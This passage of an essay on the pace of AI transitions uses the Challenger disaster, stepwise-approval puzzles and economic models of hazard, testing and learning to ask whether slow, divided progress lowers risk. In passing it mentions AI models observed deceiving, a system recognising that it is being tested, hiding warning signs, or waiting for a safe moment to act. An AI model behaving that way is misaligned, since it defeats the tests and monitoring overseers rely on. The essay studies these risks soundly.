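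Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity survived the collapse of earlier civilizations. She answers that today's world is far more connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. But the pandemic shows only that a crisis can spread everywhere, not that the world can't recover from one.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios society slides toward catastrophe with little serious opposition, but historically people have organized against changes that hurt them. This is a good criticism, though somewhat unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries. Jedlička still expects a rough transition even with resistance, because people react to what they believe is coming, much as a rumor of bankruptcy can cause a run on a sound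 bank. The resulting conflict could do more damage than the technology itself.

### Getting used to warnings

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and engineers had designed the joints so that hot gas would never damage the rings. Hot gas damaged a ring on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Tests suggested that a ring would still seal with nearly twice as much damage, so the engineers accepted some damage as normal. Shuttles came back from later flights with more damage, and the engineers took each safe return as evidence that the new level was acceptable too.

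Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She found that the people involved mostly followed the rules. By 1986 they no longer saw the damage as a sign that the design had failed, so they didn't knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather would stiffen the rings. Managers pressed them to prove that launching was unsafe, although in the past they had needed to prove that it was safe. In 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and another seven astronauts after insulating foam struck its wing, as foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights.

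Surviving a series of anomalies is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttles had completed 24 missions without losing a crew. If each flight had carried a 4 percent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe returns in a row would still have been 38 percent.

However, most decisions to change a standard in light of experience are reasonable, because people often worry about things that turn out to be harmless. A rule that stopped all work after every anomaly would be the "trial without error" that Wildavsky opposed. It is more useful to ask whether anyone can explain why the anomaly did no harm. NASA's engineers had tested how much erosion an O-ring could survive, but they didn't understand well enough what caused the erosion or how cold affected it.

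AI developers already face this choice. By 2025 researchers had observed some deceptive behavior in leading AI models, and testing for it had become a standard part of safety evaluation. This could be a competent engineering response to a new hazard, or an early stage of the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described. In 2026 OpenAI responded to a failure by pausing staff access to its long-running model rather than accepting the failure as normal.

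Christiano adds that if developers fix every small failure promptly, the public may never see a medium-sized one, and such a failure may be what it takes to persuade governments to pay for expensive precautions. Prompt repairs could therefore have an effect much like habituation, because people would see a long record of minor problems and conclude that AI causes only minor ones.

### Approving every step but not the whole

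The philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) invented a puzzle about a man who wears a device that passes electric current through his body. The device has settings from 0 to 1,000, and neighboring settings feel the same. Each week he may turn it up by one setting and collect $10,000, but he can never turn it down. Each increase looks like a good bargain. By the end he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly give back all the money to be rid of it.

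If each stage is better than the one before by one consistent standard, the last must be better than the first. So when people approve every step but would have rejected the whole change, some of their approvals were mistaken or they didn't apply the same standard throughout.

In Quinn's puzzle, the harm of one step is too small to notice, but in other cases the harm falls on someone who doesn't take part in the decision. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that companies will give up human decision-making even if they would prefer to keep some, because competitors that automate fully will undercut them. Each company makes a sensible choice for itself, but the choices together produce an economy that nobody chose.

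A gradual project also becomes harder to stop as it proceeds. Suppose a project costs 150 in three payments of 50 and will be worth 100 when complete. Nobody who knew the full cost would start it. But if optimistic estimates get the first two payments approved, a reviewer at the third stage must compare a payment of 50 with a benefit of 100, and finishing is the better choice. This is true even if the reviewer ignores the money already spent and so avoids the sunk-cost fallacy. Employees, investors and customers who come to depend on the project also have reason to argue for the next step. A reviewer may therefore approve a risk late in an AI transition that they would have refused at the beginning.

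Governments can also fall into this trap when they restrict a technology. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in their 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, worry that voluntary tests before release could lead to licenses and then to bans on publishing model weights. They ask people who favor the early steps to say where they would stop.

Their own examples show that such sequences can reverse. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed requiring access to private messages, but court rulings and executive decisions later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The reversal was possible because the software's users and makers stayed free to organize and sue, and the government could easily abandon the policy. A society that had handed most of its work to AI would find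 reversal much harder.

### More time in a dangerous middle

State risk grows with time, so a slow transition gives people longer to misuse a half-finished technology or fight over it. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose work Bostrom summarizes, describes a "time of perils" in which a society can build weapons capable of ending civilization but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could improve its chances of long-run survival by shortening that period, even if it raises the near-term danger.

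Christiano expects that an unrecoverable failure of automated systems would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when one failure could set off others. A slower transition is more likely to include such a shock. If shocks that severe come once every 20 years on average, the chance of at least one is 22 percent over five years and 53 percent over 15. People may use the extra time to make their systems sturdier, but they have to do so before the shock arrives.

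Attackers can also adopt a new technology faster than the organizations they attack. A hospital has to buy products, train staff and satisfy regulators before AI improves its security, whereas a criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread slowly through most of the economy, but they accept this point and think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies face a real risk.

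They would point to resilience, as in software security. For decades, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download many of them. Defenders have gained more than attackers because they know their own systems better and can fix what they find. The transition was rough, and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines, but it didn't require the government to restrict the tools. Their argument is weaker for war, where attackers have the same kind of resources as defenders. Growiec and Prettner think the pressure to let AI make decisions may be strongest there, and armies already use AI to identify targets.

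### Slow adoption as protection

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) present the main opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish improvements in AI methods, which can be sudden, from building products with those methods and from organizations learning to use the products well, which takes time. Most benefits and risks come from use, which they expect to spread over decades. Factory owners got little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their buildings and work around it.

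Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on doctors having already made the diagnosis. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system has to perform reliably in minor jobs before anyone gives it major ones, and that people will catch most dangerous systems along the way. On this view, slow, stepwise adoption keeps people in control.

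Cautious companies don't always lose to their competitors either. Among developers of driverless cars, Waymo moved carefully and took the lead, while Cruise lost its license after a more aggressive rollout and Uber had to sell its driverless unit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be profitable, while Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep people in control to be too slow to compete. Both could be right at different times, because supervision is worth its cost when AI makes more mistakes than its human supervisors but mostly adds cost when AI makes fewer. The driverless-car companies were competing while AI still made more mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will ever commonly make fewer mistakes than its supervisors, since they expect people who use AI tools to match AI working alone in most jobs.

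They concede that social media went differently. Companies copied TikTok's automated recommendations under competitive pressure, and regulators reacted slowly. When a car crashes, people know which company built it, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation systems cause. Loss of influence over the economy or the state would resemble social media, since no single product would be responsible. Slow adoption gives institutions time to respond, but they also need to know what to fix.

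Narayanan and Kapoor consider accumulative risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They leave military AI out of their analysis, so their case for slow adoption doesn't cover some of the worst dangers of a long transition.

As evidence of slow adoption, they cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. Their 2026 essay cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who found average economic growth, unemployment below 5 percent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse of work but only weak evidence against gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise at first and collapse only as automation nears completion.

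The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The second objection matters more here because a transition that takes decades could still end with people's work no longer needed.

### What slowness and division each make worse

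| Process | Effect of a slower pace | Effect of more steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lost influence | Little by itself, and extra time can help | Little, unless someone reviews the steps |
| Accumulated damage | Helps where society repairs itself, hurts where harm builds up every year | Little |
| Habituation | Little | Worse |
| Stepwise approval | Somewhat worse, as more people come to depend on continuing | Worse |
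| Dangerous middle | Worse | Little, unless the reviews take time |

The loss of human influence that makes gradual change seem dangerous comes from AI that can replace people and from competition that rewards replacing them, not from slowness or from dividing change into steps. Christiano says the problems he describes get worse when progress is fast. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI will speed up cultural change until people no longer have time to learn which new ideas are harmful. A slower pace would help with both if people used the time to act.

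Dividing a transition into steps makes habituation worse, because each step people survive adds to a reassuring record. A single leap gives nobody time to get used to anything, though that doesn't make it safer.

### Safeguards

Limits on pace don't prevent habituation or stepwise approval, because people can still take many small steps slowly. A limit on total change, measured from a fixed starting point, does help. For example, a government could decide in advance that AI may make no more than a certain share of decisions about benefits or criminal cases until the legislature votes again. Reviewers would then compare the current position with the original one instead of with last year's. They would also add up the risks already taken and ask whether they would approve the whole sequence if they were starting today. Quinn's man similarly needs to choose a stopping point before he begins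 and then keep to it.

Developers can guard against habituation by writing down before each release which results would make them stop, and by requiring an explanation of any anomaly before they relax the standard. Someone who isn't responsible for the schedule should judge the explanation.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly. Governments could track how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, what share of popular culture people still create, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. Governments could also require human oversight of critical decisions and tax AI revenue to support human participation. But the more these limits cost, the more reason companies have to evade them, and countries that adopt them alone may fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues expect the limits to serve mostly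 as stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human influence.

For accumulated damage, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks that spread between banks. For decisive risks, she would add central oversight of the most advanced AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about gradual loss of control. Because no single system causes it, much of the work has to happen after release, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

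In the dangerous middle of a transition, the priority is to strengthen the weakest targets early. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend using AI to find security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. Reviews of the whole sequence take time, and people remain exposed during them. It therefore makes sense to hold only a few such reviews, at capability levels chosen beforehand, and to continue the defensive work throughout.

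## Does dividing a step lower the total risk?

Whether reviews and stops are worth the time they take depends on how dividing an advance affects the total risk. In the simple hazard sum, dividing alone changes nothing, but that sum is based on the assumptions that the hazard of each stretch of the path doesn't depend on speed or on what people have observed along the way. Economists have built models that drop each of these assumptions.

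### Speed on its own

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the yearly step hazard grows with the rate of experimentation raised to a power ζ (zeta).

Suppose a society has to advance a distance *L* and moves at a steady speed *v*, so the journey takes *L*/*v* years. Each year brings a state hazard *s* and a step hazard *c* × *v*^ζ. The cumulative hazard is

*H* = (*L*/*v*) × (*s* + *c* × *v*^ζ) = *L* × (*s*/*v* + *c* × *v*^(ζ−1)).

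Without a state hazard, only the second term counts. If ζ is 1, the speed cancels out and *H* is *cL*, because moving twice as fast doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years. Gan assumes that ζ is 1. Going faster raises the total if ζ is above 1 and lowers it if ζ is below 1.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more general condition for speed to be harmful. The hazard must be strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, so that doubling the rate more than doubles the yearly hazard.

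The state hazard changes the conclusion, because the term *s*/*v* grows without limit as the speed approaches zero. However steeply the step hazard rises with speed, at a slow enough pace the state hazard adds more risk than slowness removes. The safest speed may therefore be low, but it is never zero. In the abstract of the latest version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner go further and write that the safest rate of growth "may easily be high".

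The table applies the formula to the earlier example, with a state hazard of 0.01 a year and a step hazard of 0.10 for a one-year transition.

| Length of the transition | Risk if ζ = 1 | Risk if ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10.0% | 18.5% |
| 1 year | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 3 years | 12.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 years | 13.9% | 6.8% |
| 10 years | 18.1% | 10.4% |
| 20 years | 25.9% | 18.5% |

If ζ is 1, each extra year raises the total risk unless people learn something. If ζ is 2, the safest transition takes a little over three years, and a ten-year transition is exactly as risky as a one-year transition. The safest length would rise to ten years if the state hazard were 0.001 a year, and fall to less than two if it were 0.03.

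Nobody has measured ζ for AI or for any other dangerous technology. It could well be above 1 if experiments interfere with one another, or if the same few inspectors and emergency teams have to watch all of them. Protection that experiments can share lowers ζ. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, for example, guards against every laboratory's experiments at once, so it costs no more for ten than for one. Safety equipment can't be shared this way because each laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their model overstates how much protection concurrent experiments can share.

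A convex hazard also favors a steady pace over stopping and starting. With ζ at 2, a five-year transition at constant speed has a step hazard of 0.02. If developers pause for half of that time and move twice as fast for the rest, the step hazard is 0.04. Pausing and then speeding up can therefore be worse than not pausing, unless people learn enough during the pause to make up the difference. With ζ at 1, the two paths have the same step hazard.

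### Growth that pays for protection

So far we have assumed that the hazard at each speed is fixed, but governments can spend money to lower it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this strengthens the case for speed. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have a better future to lose, so a sensible government gives up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate first rises with technology and later falls. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve on which pollution or inequality rises and then falls as a country develops.

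In their simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today, peaks in about 25 years and then declines. Civilization has about a 65 percent chance of lasting. A sudden jump equal to ten years of growth raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because society skips ten years of hazard totaling about 0.011.

That is a small gain. A ten-year pause at today's hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year would add 0.01 to the total risk. If the hazard of the step ahead is about 0.10, people would need to reduce it by only a tenth during the pause to break even. The simulation is therefore a weak argument against slowing down. It would be a much stronger one if the half-built technology itself raised the yearly hazard well above 0.1 percent.

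A government's response also changes how steeply hazard must rise with speed before a brief acceleration becomes harmful. Without a response, the break-even value of ζ is 1. With the best possible response, it is 1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1), where *β* measures how strongly sacrifices reduce the hazard and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The simulation uses *β* = 2 and *γ* = 1.5, which gives a break-even value of 5.

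This holds only once society has begun to spend on safety, which happens about 25 years from now in the simulation. Until then the break-even value stays at 1. The result also requires governments to respond as well as possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a bad enough policy failure could make acceleration dangerous, and they cite other researchers who think actual policy falls far short of the best possible response.

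### A threshold at an unknown place

A hazard rate suits a danger that strikes at random, like a machine under pressure that may break at any moment. Some dangers seem to work differently. An ice sheet may be stable up to a certain temperature and collapse above it, and nobody knows the temperature. In their 1996 paper on pollution, *Accounting for global warming risks*, the economists Tsur and Zemel treated the uncertainty as ignorance of the level that triggers the event, not as randomness in nature.

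If the threshold is fixed and there are no warning signs, dividing a step doesn't change the total risk. Whether people cross the threshold depends only on whether it lies between where they started and the highest point they reach, and taking more steps to the same destination doesn't change that.

Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, give a formula that shows the same thing step by step. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between the highest temperature so far, *T*, and an upper limit *M*. If the temperature rises to *T*′, the chance of crossing is

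(*T*′ − *T*) / (*M* − *T*).

If a path runs from 0 to 0.5 and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a single leap has a 50 percent chance of crossing it. Five steps of 0.1 have chances of 10, 11.1, 12.5, 14.3 and 16.7 percent, each given that the earlier steps were safe. Multiplying the five chances of survival gives exactly 50 percent, so the total risk is the same as for the single leap. The risk rises with each step because every safe step narrows the range where the threshold can be.

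In this model, policy can reduce the risk only by limiting peak warming. Lemoine and Traeger put their threshold, which lies no higher than 4.27°C of warming since 1900, into a standard economic model of climate change. If policymakers ignore the threshold, the best plan lets warming peak at 3.3°C, which by the formula gives about a 73 percent chance of crossing it. If they take into account the strongest kind of tipping point tested, one that amplifies later warming, the best plan limits warming to 2.8°C and the chance falls to about 58 percent. The 2015 carbon tax would then need to be about $13.50 per ton of carbon dioxide instead of $10.

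The published version of *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) describes a policymaker who learns about the threshold by observing how the climate responds in each period. This tells them little, because while warming continues, each period can end in only two ways: either the threshold has been crossed or it has not. The policymaker can therefore work out at the start what they will believe at every later stage if it has not been crossed. Pausing to observe gives them no new information, so they lose nothing by choosing their stopping point in advance.

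*Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes* (Liski and Salanié, 2019) shows how to choose where to stop. People should go on as long as the benefit of a small further advance is greater than the chance that it crosses the threshold multiplied by the damage, and then stop. They have no safety reason to go back, since the levels they have already visited are safe. Tsur and Zemel had found the same pattern, a range of pollution levels at which the best policy is to hold steady.

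Liski and Salanié also consider catastrophes that arrive some time after people cross the threshold that triggers them. In their model people cannot undo the crossing, but they can reduce the damage by retreating before the catastrophe arrives. Because of the delay, a short quiet period is only weak evidence of safety. If there is a 20 percent chance that the last advance crossed the threshold, and catastrophes follow a crossing after ten years on average, two quiet years lower that chance only to 17 percent, while twenty lower it to about 3 percent.

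People who climb quickly are more likely to have a catastrophe already on the way than people who reach the same level slowly. Liski and Salanié find that after a fast climb the best plan may be to retreat, wait until the danger has probably passed, and then advance again. This plan depends on retreat preventing the catastrophe or making it milder. If the catastrophe is human extinction and retreat does neither, people who climb slowly learn more about their danger without reducing it.

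### Adding warning signs

Dividing a step matters only when a survivable harm shows that the threshold is near. Researchers rely on this in early drug trials, where they look for mild toxicity at doses below the dangerous one.

An example with invented numbers can illustrate the effect. A society wants to climb from 0 to 1, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between them. Warning signs appear once the society is within 0.1 below the threshold. People test for signs before each step, including the first. A test detects any signs present with probability 0.8, and detection stops the climb permanently.

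| Number of equal steps | Risk if tests fail independently | Risk if all tests share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 92% |
| 5 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 5% | 20% |
| 40 | 1% | 20% |

With one step, people test only at the start, and the test can help only if the threshold lies in the first tenth of the path. The chance of that is 10 percent, and the test works 80 percent of the time, so it lowers the total risk by 8 percentage points. Each additional step, up to ten, adds a test that covers another tenth of the path and lowers the risk by another 8 points. Five steps of 0.2 leave half of the path uncovered, so people can still move from a point with no warning signs to one beyond the threshold.

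With ten steps, the tests cover the whole path once, and the remaining risk is the 20 percent chance that a test misses the signs. With twenty steps, nearly every threshold has two tests within range. If the tests fail independently, the chance that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. The total risk is slightly higher, about 5 percent, because a threshold very close to the start has only one test before it.

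If the tests share a blind spot, the second misses whatever the first missed, and doubling the number of steps from ten to twenty doesn't lower the risk. Tests might share a blind spot because the same team wrote them, because they all look for kinds of failure people have seen before, or because an AI system can tell that it is being tested. A partial blind spot also limits how far the risk can fall. If one threshold in ten gives signs that none of the tests can detect, the risk can't fall below 10 percent, however many stops people make. In that case, a different kind of test helps more than another stop.

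The width of the warning zone matters as much as the quality of the tests. If signs appeared only within 0.02 of the threshold, ten steps would leave a risk of 84 percent, and lowering it to 20 percent would take 50 steps. Yudkowsky's argument that developers get only one critical try amounts to the claim that there is no warning zone, or that a capable system would hide the signs. In either case, the risk is close to 100 percent in every row of the table. Christiano and Barak, who expect lesser failures to come first, think the zone is wide and the tests are good enough.

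People also have to know roughly how wide the warning zone is before they can choose a step size. If they guess 0.1 and the true width is 0.02, climbing in ten steps is nearly as dangerous as a single leap, even though it seems careful. Progress below the zone would not correct the guess, because no warning signs appear there, whatever the zone's width.

Extra stops also add risk because they take time. In the illustration, a climb in twenty steps makes about four more stops on average than a climb in ten. If each stop lasts long enough to add 0.01 of state hazard, the extra stops add about 0.04. That is worth accepting to cut the risk from 20 to 5 percent, but if the tests share a blind spot, the extra stops add hazard without this benefit.

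### After the warning

No climb in the illustration reaches the top, because the threshold is certain to lie somewhere on the path and every climb ends in a halt or a catastrophe. The table shows only the catastrophes, which makes the twenty-step climb look like a success. With ten steps, 80 percent of climbs halt, on average a little below halfway.

Suppose instead that there is a 50 percent chance that the path has no threshold at all. The two strategies then compare as follows.

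| | Reaches the top | Halts | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 50% | 4% | 46% |
| Ten steps | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The ten-step climb is far safer but no more likely to succeed, because the extra steps only turn catastrophes into halts. To succeed after a halt, people need something else, such as a safety method that removes or raises the threshold.

A society that halts also remains close to a threshold, with a half-built technology. If the state hazard there is 0.01 a year, the chance of a catastrophe over the next 20 years is 18 percent, nearly as high as the 20 percent risk that remained in the ten-step climb. If the society resumes the climb without a remedy, it crosses the threshold. In the original illustration, where a threshold is certain to exist, ignoring half of all warnings would raise the risk of the ten-step climb from 20 to 60 percent.

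False alarms make halts even more common. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, ten tests will stop a safe climb about 40 percent of the time, and twenty tests about 64 percent. People who know this will be tempted to dismiss the first real warning. They can find out whether a warning is a false alarm by running a second test of a different kind, if they are willing to wait for the result.

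### What a clean record proves

Even without warning signs, people learn something from surviving. How much they learn, and whether it is reassuring, depends on the kind of danger.

Consider a society that has safely taken five of ten steps. If each step has a known, independent risk of 10 percent, the risk of the sixth is still 10 percent. If there is a threshold somewhere on the path, equally likely to be at any step, the risk of the next step has doubled from 10 to 20 percent. If every step has the same unknown risk, the five safe steps are evidence that the risk is lower. Someone who initially considered every level of risk equally likely would have estimated a 50 percent risk for the first step and would now estimate about 14 percent for the sixth.

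The same five safe steps can therefore justify more confidence, less confidence or no change. People who cite a clean record as evidence of safety usually assume that the risk is unknown but constant. Even then, the evidence builds up slowly. If each trial has a risk *p* of catastrophe, the chance of *n* safe trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Showing with 95 percent confidence that *p* is below 1 percent takes about 300 trials without a catastrophe, because a risk of 1 percent or more would produce a clean record that long less than 5 percent of the time (0.99^299 is just under 0.05).

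As a rough rule, *n* safe trials rule out risks above 3/*n*. This works well for long records and slightly overstates the limit for short ones.

| Safe trials in a row | Highest risk per trial that the record leaves open |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 24 shuttle flights before Challenger ruled out only risks above 12 percent per flight. A company that has released ten AI systems without a catastrophe has ruled out only risks above 26 percent per release. To show that ten steps together carry a risk below 1 percent, people would need about 3,000 safe trials of a single step.

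Near misses are more useful because they happen more often. If engineers have good reason to think that at least ten near misses occur for every catastrophe, then about 30 trials without a near miss show that near misses happen in fewer than 10 percent of trials and catastrophes in fewer than 1 percent. This takes a tenth as many trials as counting catastrophes alone, but it relies entirely on the ratio, which people can only estimate from failures similar to the one they fear. An AI system that waited for a safe moment to act would produce no near misses.

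All these figures assume that the trials are alike. Three hundred safe runs at one level of capability are no evidence about a threshold just above it, and each new AI system is designed to differ from the last. What counts as a trial also depends on the danger. When a million people use the same model, they provide something like a million trials of whether an ordinary user will do serious harm with it, so a clean record is strong evidence about ordinary users. But they are all using one set of weights from one training run, so their use is much closer to a single trial of whether that run gave the model dangerous aims.

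## Does the evidence arrive before the next step?

In the ten-step climb, people could see a warning sign as soon as it existed, but many real harms stay hidden for years. When harms are hidden, how fast people should go depends on how they learn. Some economists assume that people learn by using a technology and others assume that they learn by waiting, which is the main reason their advice about pace differs.

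### Learning from earlier adopters

*Gradual learning from incremental actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2025) models a large group of firms or consumers who each decide when, if ever, to adopt a new technology. Nobody knows whether the technology is good or bad, and adopters can't go back. Each adopter produces a steady flow of noisy evidence that everyone can see, such as reports of breakdowns. More adopters produce more evidence, but it always takes time to come in.

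A planner who decides for the whole group must weigh the evidence that early adoption provides for later decisions against the benefit of letting people wait and choose with better information. The best plan sets a minimum level of confidence for each number of adopters, and the minimum rises as adoption spreads. When good news raises confidence above the current minimum, the planner adds adopters until the minimum rises to match. When the news is bad, everyone who has not adopted waits.

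The best plan allows more adoption at low confidence, and less at high confidence, than it would if nobody could learn. Early on, few adopters are producing evidence and many people could use it, so adding adopters is worthwhile. Later, evidence is plentiful and the people still undecided can wait for it. If the technology is good, adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then slows again.

Private adopters go more slowly than the planner would like, because they ignore the value of their evidence to others and would rather let someone else go first. With the payoffs that Laiho and colleagues use in their illustrations, once a quarter of the group has adopted, the next person stands to gain 0.75 if the technology is good and lose 0.5 if it is bad. If nobody could learn, that person would adopt once they were 40 percent confident that the technology was good. Someone who can watch the earlier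 adopters waits for 82 percent confidence, and would wait for 94 percent if the evidence were half as noisy. Because better evidence makes private adopters more patient, their learning stays slow however precise the evidence becomes, whereas a planner would use very precise evidence to learn almost at once.

Early adoption is risky because a bad technology can look good for a while. Suppose people start out 50 percent confident that a technology is good, but it is bad. Misleading evidence has a 22 percent chance of ever raising their confidence to 82 percent, and a 67 percent chance of ever raising it to 60 percent. A planner who expands at lower confidence learns sooner but commits people to bad technologies more often.

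These results depend on adoption being irreversible. If people could switch back freely, waiting would have no special value, and the chance to learn would only be a reason to use the technology more.

### Learning that comes with time

Laiho and colleagues assume that a bad technology hurts only its adopters. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that part of the harm falls on other people, and they find that private firms adopt too fast. The two findings are compatible, because adopters go too slowly when others benefit from their evidence and too fast when others suffer the damage. Releasing a powerful AI system can both give others useful evidence and harm them. If the possible damage is a catastrophe, it probably matters far more than the evidence lost by waiting.

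In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about a new technology's risk by waiting. The technology improves faster than the old one but may cause a disaster. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random time, no matter how many sectors of the economy are using the technology, so each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. When a disaster strikes, some of the sectors using the technology can't switch back to the old one.

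In their example, the chance that the technology will ever cause a disaster starts at 20 percent, and the disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology are then stuck with yearly damage worth one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to 8 percent, and after 40 years to 3 percent. The best plan lets the sectors with the least potential for harm adopt first. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Adoption is complete after about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and after almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

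A faster-improving technology should take longer to spread fully, because the damage it could do grows with its capability. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, its first users should start sooner, after about 9 years rather than 18, but its last users should start much later.

This advice makes sense only if people can learn by waiting. In the example, people spend the first 9 or 18 years learning about a technology that nobody uses. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. They accept that early use might teach people more, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

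### Learning that comes from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so harm can't be discovered if nobody uses the technology.

Suppose that a period of full use brings a benefit of 1, that the harm, if it exists, is 3 a period, and that the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. If nobody could learn whether the harm exists, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below a third. Now suppose that the chance is 40 percent and people can undo adoption. Full use in the first period loses 0.2 on average, but it reveals whether the technology is harmful. People can then stop if it is harmful and continue if it is safe, which adds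 an average of 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. Adopting everywhere at once is the best choice, and it remains so until the chance of harm reaches about 49 percent.

If people can't undo adoption, being able to learn makes optimists more careful and pessimists bolder. At a 30 percent chance of harm, people would adopt fully if they couldn't learn, but should start at about 59 percent of full adoption if they can. At 35 percent, they would not adopt at all if they couldn't learn, but should start at about 46 percent if they can.

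A regulator may be able to get the evidence before a technology is widely used. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer testing an AI system on a limited group, where the chance of learning something rises steeply with the first testers and more slowly after that. If 100,000 testers were certain to produce the evidence, 1,000 might have a 10 percent chance of doing so and 25,000 a 50 percent chance. When the harm is uncertain enough, the best policy in the model is a mandatory test of limited size, after which the regulator approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. Taxes on harm work less well because optimistic developers underestimate what they will owe. Guerreiro and colleagues give Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of such a test.

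Their argument for testing no longer holds if nobody can reverse the first release. The regulator should then allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest. Gans still favors some early use in that case, because in his model only the early adopters are unable to go back. That assumption is reasonable for a system that hospitals buy one at a time, but much less so for a model whose weights anyone can download, since a single release can reach everybody.

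### The delay rule

Gans assumes, as do Guerreiro and colleagues, that the results of the first period are known before anyone decides about the second. If the results came later, Gans's planner would gain nothing from early use. At a 40 percent chance of harm, people would lose 0.2 in the first period and then face the second knowing no more than before. In a stepwise plan, the interval between steps must therefore be longer than the delay between causing a harm and seeing it.

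Suppose a company releases a stronger AI system every six months, the number of users doubles with each release, and serious harm becomes visible just over eighteen months after the release that caused it.

| Month | Release | Users | Results in so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First | 1 million | None |
| 6 | Second | 2 million | None |
| 12 | Third | 4 million | None |
| 18 | Fourth | 8 million | None |
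| 19 | None | 8 million | First release |

The company makes three more releases before it finds out how the first one went. By then eight times as many people are using a much stronger system. The company's record is perfect at month 18 only because no harm could have shown up yet. If each release has a 2 percent chance of setting off a serious harm, there is by then an 8 percent chance that at least one serious harm is already on its way, and canceling the fifth release won't prevent it. If releases came two years apart, the company would never be waiting for more than one result, and the chance would be 2 percent.

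Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, call this probability the legacy of the past. A large legacy can be a reason to retreat, as in their 2019 model, or to go further. If retreating would do little to soften the catastrophe, people may as well enjoy the technology's benefits while they last. A company that has advanced too fast to see the results of its earlier steps could use the same reasoning to justify advancing again.

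A delay can also cancel the benefit of small steps. In the ten-step climb, testing for warning signs lowered the risk from 92 to 20 percent. But if the signs take just over eighteen months to show and people climb 0.1 every six months, they will have climbed another 0.3 by the time they can see a sign. That is three times the width of the warning zone, so they will already have crossed the threshold. The risk is then 92 percent again, the same as for a single leap.

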